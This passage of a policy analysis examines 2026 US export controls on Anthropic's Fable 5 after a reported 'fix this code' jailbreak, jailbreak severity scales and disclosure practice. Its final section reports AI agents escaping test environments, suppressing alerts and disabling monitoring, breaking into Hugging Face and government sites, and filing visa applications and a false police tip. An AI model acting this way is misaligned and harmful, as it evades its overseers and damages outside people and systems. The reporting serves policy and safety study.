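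Commerce's strongest reply would be that access might give away the technology through distillation, in which a foreign laboratory puts a huge number of questions to a model and trains its own on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because the regulations already deal with a similar case. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet giving that version to a foreigner in the United States isn't a deemed export.

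The regulation on military intelligence also concerns particular countries, but the order applied to people from every country. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking skills give some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but calls a worldwide restriction on these grounds unprecedented. Lawyers disagree about how serious these problems are. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear, while Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to have the order struck down, and Lutnick lifted the controls a week later.

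Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had asked Lutnick similar questions on 18 June, in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 act sets out for emerging technologies. They also asked what tests it had relied on, whether other models had the same capability and whether officials had first given Anthropic a chance to fix the flaw. A slower procedure would have forced the department to answer most of these questions before it acted, but an "is informed" letter allowed officials to go from a phone call to a worldwide restriction in about a day.

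### Where the accounts conflict

Four disputed points affect how to judge the case. Albergotti (2026) first reported one of them in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. The day after the order, David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave the fullest defence of it under his own name in a post on X.

| Question | One account | Another account |
|---|---|---|
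| Did the government ask Amazon for its view? | Yes, according to an unnamed source familiar with Amazon's discussions, in a Politico report that Nolan cites | Jassy raised the flaw himself, according to two unnamed sources familiar with Amazon (Herrera and Nolan) |
| Did Anthropic refuse to fix the flaw? | Yes, according to Sacks, on the record | Officials gave it 90 minutes and no details, according to an unnamed Anthropic source (Axios) |
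| Did Chinese access play a part? | Yes, in part, according to one unnamed source (Albergotti) | Officials never raised it, according to an Anthropic spokesperson |
| Did the government make its own assessment first? | Yes, according to Kessler, on the record (S&P Global) | Officials had offered only verbal evidence by the evening of the order, according to Anthropic |

Both accounts of how Amazon came to speak come from people close to the company, and both could be true. Officials may have asked Amazon for its general view of Fable 5 before Jassy mentioned the flaw, or Politico's source may have been thinking of when White House staff told Jassy to call Bessent. Amazon's public statement that governments often "seek our counsel on potential security risks" suggests a request but doesn't confirm one. If officials did ask, Amazon was less free to stay silent than if it had come forward unprompted,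 because the government is also one of its customers.

Reuters quotes Sacks as writing that Amodei "refused" to "fix the jail break or de-deploy the model". Anthropic's complaint that it got no details doesn't fully answer this, because Amazon had already told the company about the flaw and Amodei evidently knew enough to argue that it was minor. But Anthropic later needed more than two weeks to produce a fix that the government accepted, so with 90 minutes' notice it could realistically comply only by withdrawing the models. Amodei seems to have refused to do that. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access instead of dismissing it.

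The evidence about China is the weakest. Albergotti writes that it is unclear which group had gained access, how it did so or how the White House found out. Lutnick cited a risk from foreign military intelligence, but he had to cite one to use that regulation, so his letter doesn't corroborate the story. If the group gained access to Mythos some other way, fixing the flaw that Amazon found would not have kept it out.

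Kessler told the House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on an evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said that was the job of CAISI, the department's testing centre. The US official who described Lutnick's calls also said that the government ran its own tests, but only "once it became apparent that the issue needed to be addressed", which could mean before or after the order. Any test of Amazon's finding before the letter went out had to fit into about a day. CAISI had already tested Fable 5's safeguards, but it appears to have published nothing about the case, so outsiders can't tell how much evidence the government had beyond Amazon's report when it issued the order.

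### Amazon's reasons to report and to stay silent

Amazon was an investor in Anthropic, its cloud host, a customer and a competitor. Each role gave it different reasons to report the flaw or keep it private.

Amazon had a lot to lose as an investor in Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan put its investment at $13 billion or more since 2023. Fortune (2026) counts about $8 billion, with up to $25 billion more committed, and credits Anthropic with more than half of Amazon's record profit in the previous quarter. Anthropic had also filed to list its shares, so the order against its best product came at a bad time for every shareholder. An investor would normally want the developer to fix a flaw quietly, but it might still report one if it feared that a real attack would cost more than an interruption.

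Amazon supplies the chips on which Anthropic trains and runs its models, and sells access to Claude through its own cloud service, so it loses sales while a model is offline. But if hackers exploited a weakness in a model on Amazon's platform to attack a bank, the bank and the government would both want to know whether Amazon had been aware of it. Amazon would be in a much better position to answer if it had already warned officials. Its spokesperson explained the company's contact with the government by citing its role as a cloud provider for public and private customers.

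Amazon also uses Anthropic's models. It had joined Glasswing to search its own software for vulnerabilities, so it wanted its defenders to have a powerful hacking tool and attackers not to have it. The shutdown removed access for both groups. One Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that some colleagues joked that the company had "snitched", while others regretted that they never got to try Fable 5.

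Finally, Amazon trains its own AI models, and a company can gain when a rival's leading product disappears. Officials should worry most about this motive because it gives a company a reason to exaggerate. The sources familiar with Amazon said Jassy told Bessent that he was concerned about the hacking abilities of every frontier model. He would be unlikely to say that if he were trying to single out Anthropic, though these sources may well have wanted to show him in a good light. Herrera and Nolan consider it almost certain that Jassy knew how strained Anthropic's relations with the administration were.

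The published evidence doesn't show which motive mattered most. Rivalry alone seems an unlikely explanation, because so much of Amazon's profit depended on Anthropic's success. It is also unclear whether Jassy expected export controls. He may have wanted the government to press for a quick fix, much as the testing firm's director in the Larch example wanted only to prevent a hasty launch. Once he had told Bessent, the response was up to officials, and Amazon stepped back from the negotiations that followed.

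### The return of the models

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but by Tuesday the talks were deadlocked. According to the US official in Axios, the company came wanting to prove it had already solved the problem. CAISI and the NSA told it that the changes weren't good enough, and it made more. Staff from the White House, the Treasury and the Commerce Department also took part, and the agency heads gradually approved the result.

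On 26 June Lutnick lifted part of the order. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that his letter allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 again to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained restricted. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, became available again first, probably because the government could decide exactly which organisations would have it.

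He ended the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, in a letter to Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown that Cyber Security News (2026) quotes. The controls had lasted 18 days. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models, including the company's own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. The company concluded that the flaw had exposed none of the hacking ability that set Mythos apart. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but outside security experts who commented on the Amazon report mostly agreed. However, Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, said on television that he agreed with the administration, according to the law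 firm Steptoe.

The fix was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches a conversation and blocks risky requests. Anthropic said the classifier stopped the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, but also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article in a newsletter whose publisher sits on Amazon's board, reports that some users complained after the relaunch that the model was more restricted than before.

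When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic says Opus 4.8 could also find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, so the fix may have done little to limit what a determined user could learn. That would support Anthropic's view that the flaw was minor. It would also mean that the government kept a product off the market for 18 days and got little extra security from the fix.

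Anthropic also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This seems to conflict with the US official's claim that CAISI had rejected the company's first changes. The two accounts could both be true if CAISI thought the safeguards strong by the industry's standards but still wanted this particular gap closed before the relaunch. Both accounts come from parties to the dispute, and CAISI's own report would show whether this explanation is right.

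### What Anthropic promised the government

By the end of June, Anthropic had promised to tell the government much more about its models than it had before. Its published commitments on sharing information were to:

- give designated agencies early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release
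- investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly and notify the government about them
- share the new safeguards it builds in response, so that officials can test them independently
- send the government its reports on threats before it publishes them
- take part in the federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the June executive order set up

The company also offered staff and computing power for joint research and promised to work on a voluntary industry standard. Separately, it began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

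Anthropic presented all this as an extension of nearly two years of cooperation, but Lutnick treated the cooperation as a condition. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the controls after the company agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report any malicious activity. The department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments. Anthropic therefore has a reporting duty that no statute created, and breaking it could lead to a shutdown.

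The two descriptions of that duty also differ. Anthropic promised to report "significant" jailbreaks and misuse patterns, whereas Lutnick's condition covers any malicious activity. Among hundreds of millions of users, somebody is probably trying to misuse a Claude model at any moment, so a literal reading would produce more reports than officials could handle. A narrower reading leaves Anthropic to decide what is serious enough to report, at least until the department objects.

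At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next frontier laboratory to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they ignored the process in the executive order. OpenAI had already adapted without any public order against it. On 26 June, it previewed GPT-5.6 to the government and released it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials.

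## How serious a reported flaw must be before a government acts

When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5, governments had no agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak must be before they step in, as Anthropic pointed out when it announced the model's return. Such a standard is an evidence threshold, the amount and kind of evidence an agency requires before it acts. A higher threshold means an agency restricts fewer products that were never dangerous, but is more likely to act only after someone gets hurt.

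People often argued about the June order as if it raised a single question, whether the flaw was serious. It raised four:

- Is the finding real?
- Does it give an attacker anything that other tools don't?
- How likely is harm before the developer fixes the flaw?
- Is the government's measure proportionate to that harm?

A real flaw may not justify a shutdown if attackers can do the same damage without it. Suppose officials estimate a 1-in-1,000 chance that somebody will use a flaw to do $100 billion of damage to banks before the developer fixes it. The expected loss is $100 million, so a shutdown that costs the developer and its users $50 million would be worthwhile if it prevented the whole loss. If the attacker could do the same damage with a model that anyone can download, the shutdown would prevent almost none of it.

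### What Amazon's researchers showed

Nobody seriously disputed that Amazon's finding was real. Katie Moussouris gave the most detailed public description of it. She founded the firm Luta Security, co-wrote the international standards for disclosing software flaws, and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. Anthropic had shared the research with her and asked for her assessment, apparently before the order. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

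Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* reports that the researchers used open-source programs with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused when they asked it to "review the code for security issues", but complied when they then asked it to "fix this code". Through several manual steps, they turned its output into scripts that tested the patches.

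Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work, because defenders find, fix and test flaws every day. But Kahn (2026) points out in *'Fix this code'* that a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same process to find holes in other people's software. A script that checks a patch usually has to attempt the attack the patch should stop, so running it against an unpatched system demonstrates the exploit. That may be why Moussouris describes patch tests, while Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* cites people familiar with Amazon's concerns who describe "proofs of concept", the security term for such demonstrations.

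### A severity scale for jailbreaks

In July Anthropic published an early draft of the scale it had begun to develop with Amazon and other companies. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The scorer adds up marks on four criteria:

- *Capability gain*: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including other AI models
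- *Breadth*: how many different targets or kinds of attack the technique works on
- *Ease of weaponisation*: how little effort and skill with AI models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack
- *Discoverability*: how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique

If a jailbreak's capability gain is zero, it is rated CJS-0 and scoring stops. Otherwise the total score sets a minimum level, which the scorer may raise but not lower. For example, the scorer may raise the level when the model has revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software.

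The latest version of the idea comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In November it released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework, which has four very similar criteria, each scored from 0 to 3. Capability gain again counts most and sets both a floor and a ceiling for the rest. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework in the meantime. Tom's Hardware calls the two documents strikingly similar but couldn't confirm that Anthropic contributed to the Forum's.

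Both scales resemble CVSS, which has scored the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10 since 2005, according to the security company Sophos. Kumari writes in *Explained* that the Forum wants a common measure to help developers see which weaknesses need attention. A government could use the same ratings, but it would still have to decide what action each rating justifies.

### Two cases on the scale

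The table below scores Amazon's finding and an invented jailbreak, using the Forum's descriptions of what earns a 0 and a 3. In the invented case, a research team spends four months and a large computing budget testing a new model from the fictional developer Larch. The team finds a passage of text that makes the model's safeguards ignore any request that follows it. A novice who pastes in the passage can get the model to write malware or autonomously break into a network. The team tells only Larch.

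| Criterion | Amazon's finding | Invented universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0: weaker models could find the same flaws | 3: the model works as if it had no safeguards |
| Scope | 1: works on many programs, but only to find and fix flaws | 3: works for unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of deployment | 1: a simple prompt, then several manual steps | 3: the model does nearly all the work |
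| Ease of discovery | 3: anyone can read the prompt in the press | 0: took months and a large budget |

Amazon's finding ranks at the bottom of the scale because it scores zero for capability gain, even though the technique is now public. The invented jailbreak is serious even though it is still secret. If the text leaked, its discovery score would immediately rise from 0 to 3, and Larch might have only hours to respond.

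These scores are illustrative, and several are debatable. Discovery might deserve a low score because few people knew what Amazon's researchers had typed on the day of the order. Under Anthropic's draft, a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero. But a technique so easy to find that it is effectively public gets the highest score, and any programmer could type "fix this code" without meaning to get around anything.

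### How the score depends on the scorer

The score of zero for capability gain matters most, and it is based on Anthropic's own tests, in which weaker models found the same vulnerabilities. Those vulnerabilities were already known or had been planted. The tests are good evidence that Amazon's report demonstrated no new danger. They are weaker evidence about what the prompt could do with a program whose flaws only a Mythos-class model can find, because Anthropic describes replicating only the vulnerabilities in the report. An official who suspected that the prompt would also work on harder targets could reasonably have scored the gain at 2 or 3 until somebody checked.

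Scorers also have to choose which existing tools to compare against, and that baseline changes over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to the flaw then would have been severe, but today it would add nothing because every scanner detects the flaw. The baseline for Mythos changed within months. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that in Anthropic's tests on exploits for Google's Chrome browser, Mythos succeeded in 56 of 410 attempts and GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, succeeded in 50. A score of 3 for a jailbreak that released all of Mythos's hacking ability would therefore have been much easier to justify in June than it is now.

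The fact that other models will do the same task lowers a flaw's score on Anthropic's scale but can raise it on 0DIN's. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a 0-to-10 formula in which 40% of the score depends on how many vendors and models a technique affects. If "fix this code" got past the safeguards of every model on the market, it would earn up to four points for that alone. This formula measures how widespread a weakness is, which is useful to the industry as a whole. Anthropic's scale is closer to what an official needs to know before restricting a model, because it measures what an attacker gains from that model.

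Moussouris's main argument was that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse at defence. The later classifier partly supports this, since it blocked more harmless coding requests. She saw the difficulty of fixing the behaviour as a reason to leave the model alone, but in Anthropic's draft, the lack of a near-term fix is a reason to raise the severity level.

Finally, the people who score a flaw's severity may have a stake in the result. A developer wants a low score for its own model, and a competitor may want a high one. An official who dismisses a flaw that hackers then use will take the blame, while the harm from an unnecessary shutdown falls mostly on other people. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agreed with Anthropic that the jailbreak was "minor" at most, while admitting it knew little about the specifics.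 It also noted that the company was trying to write rules for its whole industry. Anthropic's choice of Moussouris as a reviewer didn't settle the matter for the administration either. According to an Axios report that Kahn cites, an unnamed source said the White House saw her as a "radical Democrat" and that asking her for a review may have inflamed the dispute.

### Telling the maker first

Software security has an established procedure for handling dangerous flaws, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder tells the maker privately and either sets a deadline or agrees on one with the maker, often 90 days. The maker investigates and releases a fix, and the finder then publishes the details. If the deadline passes without a fix, the finder may publish anyway, which gives the maker a reason to hurry. A government cyber agency can act as a go-between when the maker doesn't answer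 or the flaw affects many companies. Finders usually shorten the deadline if attackers are already using the flaw.

Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the flaw, which is the normal first step. But Amazon's chief executive spoke to senior officials no more than two days after the launch, while Anthropic was apparently still assessing the report. Amazon published nothing, so it gave attackers no help. Its larger departure from normal practice was to tell officials who could have the product restricted, rather than a go-between who would try to get the flaw fixed.

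Jailbreaks may warrant different treatment from ordinary software flaws. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change the safeguards for all users at once, without waiting for customers to install a patch, so 90 days may be far too long to allow for a fix. But the developer may never be able to fix every jailbreak. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to them. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions research by one of its authors that combined simple public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models. A government that shut down a model for every jailbreak would soon leave few models available.

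The article argues that developers must give outside researchers effective channels for reporting what they find. After the June dispute, Anthropic opened one for Fable 5 on the bug-reporting platform HackerOne. Amazon already had another option through the Frontier Model Forum, which it joined in May 2024 (Frontier Model Forum, *Publications*). In March 2025, the Forum's member companies agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks (Frontier Model Forum, *FMF Information Sharing*). It isn't publicly known whether Amazon used that channel for Fable 5.

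### The planned clearinghouse

Section 2(d) of Trump's executive order of 2 June also provides for a government channel, which Anthropic calls an "interagency cybersecurity vulnerability clearinghouse", where several agencies would handle reports of flaws. Axios expected the clearinghouse to cover AI models as well as ordinary software. It would sort the reports by urgency, a step largely skipped for Amazon's finding. The reports about AI models would include jailbreaks and prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads.

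Amazon's chief executive called the Treasury Secretary nine days after the order was issued, and the government was still setting up the clearinghouse in mid-June. Axios questioned whether the administration had enough cybersecurity experts left to run it, after several departures from the White House and the sidelining of the main federal cyber agency. It is unclear whether the clearinghouse now takes reports about jailbreaks. The SI Force has been designing its own channel for such reports since October, which suggests officials didn't think existing arrangements were enough.

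### The arguments for and against acting in June

Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter, organised by former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, asking the government to lift the controls. They conceded that Mythos-class models were good at finding flaws and turning them into attacks, but said the models were "not uniquely good at these tasks". They also argued that the order took the best tools from defenders while Chinese models kept improving. Stamos told Axios that the government had set a precedent against American models doing defensive security research. Other experts feared that developers would now remove abilities that defenders rely on.

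The signatories' experience makes the letter credible about how defenders work. The letter is weaker evidence about Amazon's finding, because Moussouris appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the research. Her colleagues were assuming that nothing in it could justify the order.

Moussouris also had in mind a precedent from 2013, when the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which several dozen countries coordinate their export controls, added "intrusion software" to its list. The wording was so broad that it also covered people who reported flaws or responded to attacks. She served on the American expert group that spent years winning exemptions for them. Officials who write a control in a hurry may well restrict defenders again, since attackers and defenders use many of the same tools.

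The case for the order starts with the underlying model's hacking ability. According to Kahn, Mythos was the first model to complete both simulated networks that Britain's AI Security Institute uses to test this ability. Techzine quotes a claim that the NSA had Mythos breaking into classified systems "not in weeks, but in hours". If only safeguards kept such a model from the public, officials could reasonably treat any flaw in them as a warning that other safeguards might fail. If officials waited for proof of harm, they might not learn of an attack until the damage was done.

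That argument supports a low threshold for investigating and perhaps for a short pause. It does less to justify the department's order, which also covered Mythos 5. Mythos 5 users already had fewer safeguards, so the flaw in Fable 5 was a poor reason to take Mythos 5 away from them. Officials may have had other reasons, such as the reported Chinese access, but Amazon's finding was not evidence for those.

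If weak safeguards were the concern, Fable 5 was also not an obvious place to start. In July, after the relaunch, the research group FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions. The testers got past the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, but not those of Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The Fable 5 they tested had the new classifier, so the result doesn't show how the original would have done. Even a good result may not last long, since by August AI Frontiers had reported a jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

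### What a statutory process could add

Congress could settle some of these questions before the next flaw is reported. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, would give federal science, security and health agencies six months to write a common hazard scale for AI, with required safeguards for each level. The scale would be modeled on the categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. Independent examiners working inside the companies would check the safeguards. Anthropic has also called for codified rules that apply equally to all frontier developers.

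Officials could use a hazard scale to identify the models that deserve the closest attention, but they would still need a way to judge a particular flaw. A statute could require an examiner with no stake in the developer or its competitors to reproduce the finding and compare it with what other available models can do. The agency would then show its evidence to the developer, set a deadline for a response, and choose the narrowest measure that would work. Any restriction could expire after a few weeks unless the agency justified renewing it.

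Under such rules, the officials in the first Larch example would have learned before requiring a licence that the jailbreak worked in only 3 of 20 tries and that Larch could fix it in four days. They would also have had to find out whether older models could write the same code.

If the text of the hypothetical universal jailbreak leaked, attackers could use it during the week of testing and replies, so legislators would need to allow an emergency order that took effect at once and required evidence soon afterwards. Unless they defined an emergency narrowly, officials could use this exception in almost any case that worried them. The government reportedly called the June case a "national security threat", for example.

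## What follows when a developer reports its own incidents

OpenAI and Anthropic both reported incidents of their own between July and October 2026. They were describing events that had already happened, whereas Amazon's warning to officials in the Fable 5 case was about what attackers might do with another company's model. California later sued OpenAI, the White House responded to Anthropic by telling the whole industry to report incidents, and the FTC is investigating both companies.

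### OpenAI and the Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face told the public about the attack before OpenAI did. The dates for the attack itself come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and from Fortune's coverage, and the later ones from officials' releases and the press:

- 11 to 13 July: hundreds of OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face
- 16 July: Hugging Face discloses the attack
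- 20 July: OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible
- 21 July: OpenAI announces an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)
- August: a coalition of state attorneys general demands transparency from OpenAI, as Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* records
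- by September: California announces a formal investigation
- 29 September: California serves a subpoena on OpenAI, according to California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)
- 16 November: California sues

OpenAI identified its agents seven days after the attack ended and told the public the next day. California issued the subpoena 70 days after that announcement and sued 48 days later.

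According to the state's complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when the victim, Hugging Face, informed it of the attack. OpenAI therefore had less choice about disclosing than the word "self-disclosure" suggests. Hugging Face had already gone public and had its own records, so OpenAI could hardly have hidden its part in the attack for long.

OpenAI's later reports were more clearly voluntary. One came in the week before Attorney General Rob Bonta served the subpoena, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The company had found this while reviewing its models' past activity. Bonta had opened his investigation over Hugging Face, but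 he described the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into incidents at OpenAI. The new disclosure may have helped broaden it.

### What California took from OpenAI's own statements

In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about the safety of its testing and letting its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. It also alleges a public nuisance, which in California means something that affects a community or a considerable number of people. On the nuisance claim, the state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value, according to IBTimes UK.

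Many of the allegations rest on things OpenAI itself had published or told the state. The last column of the table below lists the claim each allegation seems to fit best, though the state could use most of them for both claims.

| Allegation | Where it comes from | Claim it best supports |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI promised robust monitoring and secure test environments | Its public statements | Unfair competition: these are the statements that allegedly misled people |
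| OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade | Its public statements | Both: it could have foreseen the attack |
| OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face | Its own account | Both: its monitoring was poor |
| Agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring | Its report of early October | Unfair competition: the facts differed from the promises |
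| More capable models are harder to supervise | Its research report about a month later | Public nuisance: the risk will grow |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing | What it told the attorney general's office | Public nuisance: the problem recurs |

To prove deception, the state needs a misleading statement and facts that contradict it, and OpenAI supplied some of both. However, a report from October doesn't show what the company knew when it made its promises before July. The complaint alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. If OpenAI missed the signs, it may have believed its assurances. The state could still argue that they misled people, but its allegation that OpenAI acted "knowingly" is much stronger if somebody saw the signs, because the company would then have known its assurances were unreliable.

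The two sides also disagree about whether anyone could have predicted the attack. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that OpenAI called it unprecedented and a "warning shot" for the world. Bonta calls it "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous in an environment they could escape from. OpenAI's earlier warnings help him, since it is hard for a company to claim to be surprised by a danger it has described for years. But OpenAI could answer that it had warned about people using AI to attack computers, which is different from predicting that hundreds of its own agents would work together to break into another company.

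### The figure of 80

A company's disclosure can change as officials repeat it, as happened with OpenAI's count of the times it lost control of its agents. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the count OpenAI gave the attorney general's office was higher than any the company had made public or outside researchers had found. Bonta then called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK points out that the company had reported these cases itself and that they were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been brief and harmless. Without a description of each incident, a reader can't tell whether only one was serious or many were.

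The state blames OpenAI for that uncertainty. It says the company answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI denies stonewalling. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had not identified another incident as severe as the one involving Hugging Face (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*).

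Both accounts may be accurate, because a company can give helpful briefings and still hand over few documents. The figure of 80 shows that OpenAI told the state at least one important thing it had not published. It probably gave that figure in a briefing or a letter, since the state says its subpoenas produced so little. Disclosing a total also carries less legal risk than providing 80 detailed accounts, each of which might be evidence of a separate violation.

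California is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the total would be $400,000. If it counted one violation for each of a million misled customers, the total would be $5 billion. The total therefore depends far more on what the court counts as a violation than on whether there were 80 incidents or 90. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and wants a judge to order changes to its practices.

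Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the case could lead to an order for better monitoring. He said it could also produce a fuller account of what happened, because each side can demand evidence from the other before trial. Myrow adds that the public may not get that account if the parties settle.

Pusateri's main public reply was that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since July and to its stronger safeguards. NPR reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that Bonta said in September he was examining Anthropic too, but the November suit names only OpenAI.

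The scale of the Hugging Face attack explains the difference between the OpenAI and Anthropic cases better than location does. About 700 agents took part, and the attack lasted two and a half days. Myrow suggests that California has an advantage because OpenAI is based there, but Anthropic is based there too. Another possible explanation is that Bonta has not finished with Anthropic.

### The intrusion in Australia

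The state disputes OpenAI's claim that no other incident was as severe, citing an intrusion in June, about a month before the Hugging Face attack. In that intrusion, according to Myrow, an OpenAI agent hacked into an Australian government portal for health statistics.

It is hard to say which incident was worse, because the attack on Hugging Face was clearly larger but the Australian intrusion may have exposed more sensitive material. The complaint describes "foreign government databases storing sensitive health information", which sounds graver than Myrow's "health statistics portal". Statistics may contain nothing about identifiable people, but IBTimes UK reports that the state alleges the models reached data that was not public.

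The order of events matters more to the state's case. According to the complaint, OpenAI and others identified further attacks only after the one on Hugging Face. If those attacks include the Australian intrusion, as the mention of foreign health databases suggests, at least two weeks passed before anyone traced it to OpenAI. In that case, at least part of any delay in OpenAI's notice to Australia came from poor detection. If an engineer had found the June intrusion at the time, OpenAI would have known that agents could get out of the test environment and might have closed the gap before July.

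The intrusion was public by 10 October. A Polish news report on Anthropic's latest incidents, TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*, listed it among earlier cases in which OpenAI models had broken into government websites.

### Anthropic's visa applications and false police tip

Anthropic's October report is a purer case of self-disclosure, because the people affected don't seem to have known that an AI model was involved. The model under test submitted one of its 20 visa applications in May and the other 19 in August. Anthropic discovered the applications in late September, along with the false homicide tip that Philadelphia police had received in July.

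Anthropic notified the State Department on Thursday 8 October and published a report the next day. The report confirmed several incidents, including one in Philadelphia, but did not name the federal agencies. A State Department official said the model had not compromised any of the department's systems (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*).

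The White House's SI Force responded on 9 October with a statement that it gave first to Axios, which reported it in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The article appeared early that evening in Washington, and TVN24 says Anthropic published its report late in the evening. The force therefore seems to have been responding to the company's private notices, before the report was public.

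The statement said that AI companies must disclose incidents promptly, act quickly to remedy them, work with the owners of affected systems, and cooperate fully with federal and state law enforcement. It also demanded that Anthropic be completely open with those affected and with the public, and make amends to anyone it had harmed. It warned against late notice, inadequate repairs and a lack of accountability.

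Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, describes the statement as the task force's first "action" and a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI companies. But the statement's legal effect is doubtful. A White House task force generally can't impose a duty on private companies without a statute, or a rule that an agency makes under one. The accounts by Aydogan and TVN24 mention neither, and the statement named no penalties.

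The government had more leverage over Anthropic in particular, because Lutnick's condition required the company to report malicious activity or risk the return of export controls. Officials might have argued that a false murder tip was malicious and that Anthropic had reported it too late. Anthropic could have answered that the condition was about people misusing its models, and that no human had intended to deceive the police. TVN24's account of the statement contains no such threat.

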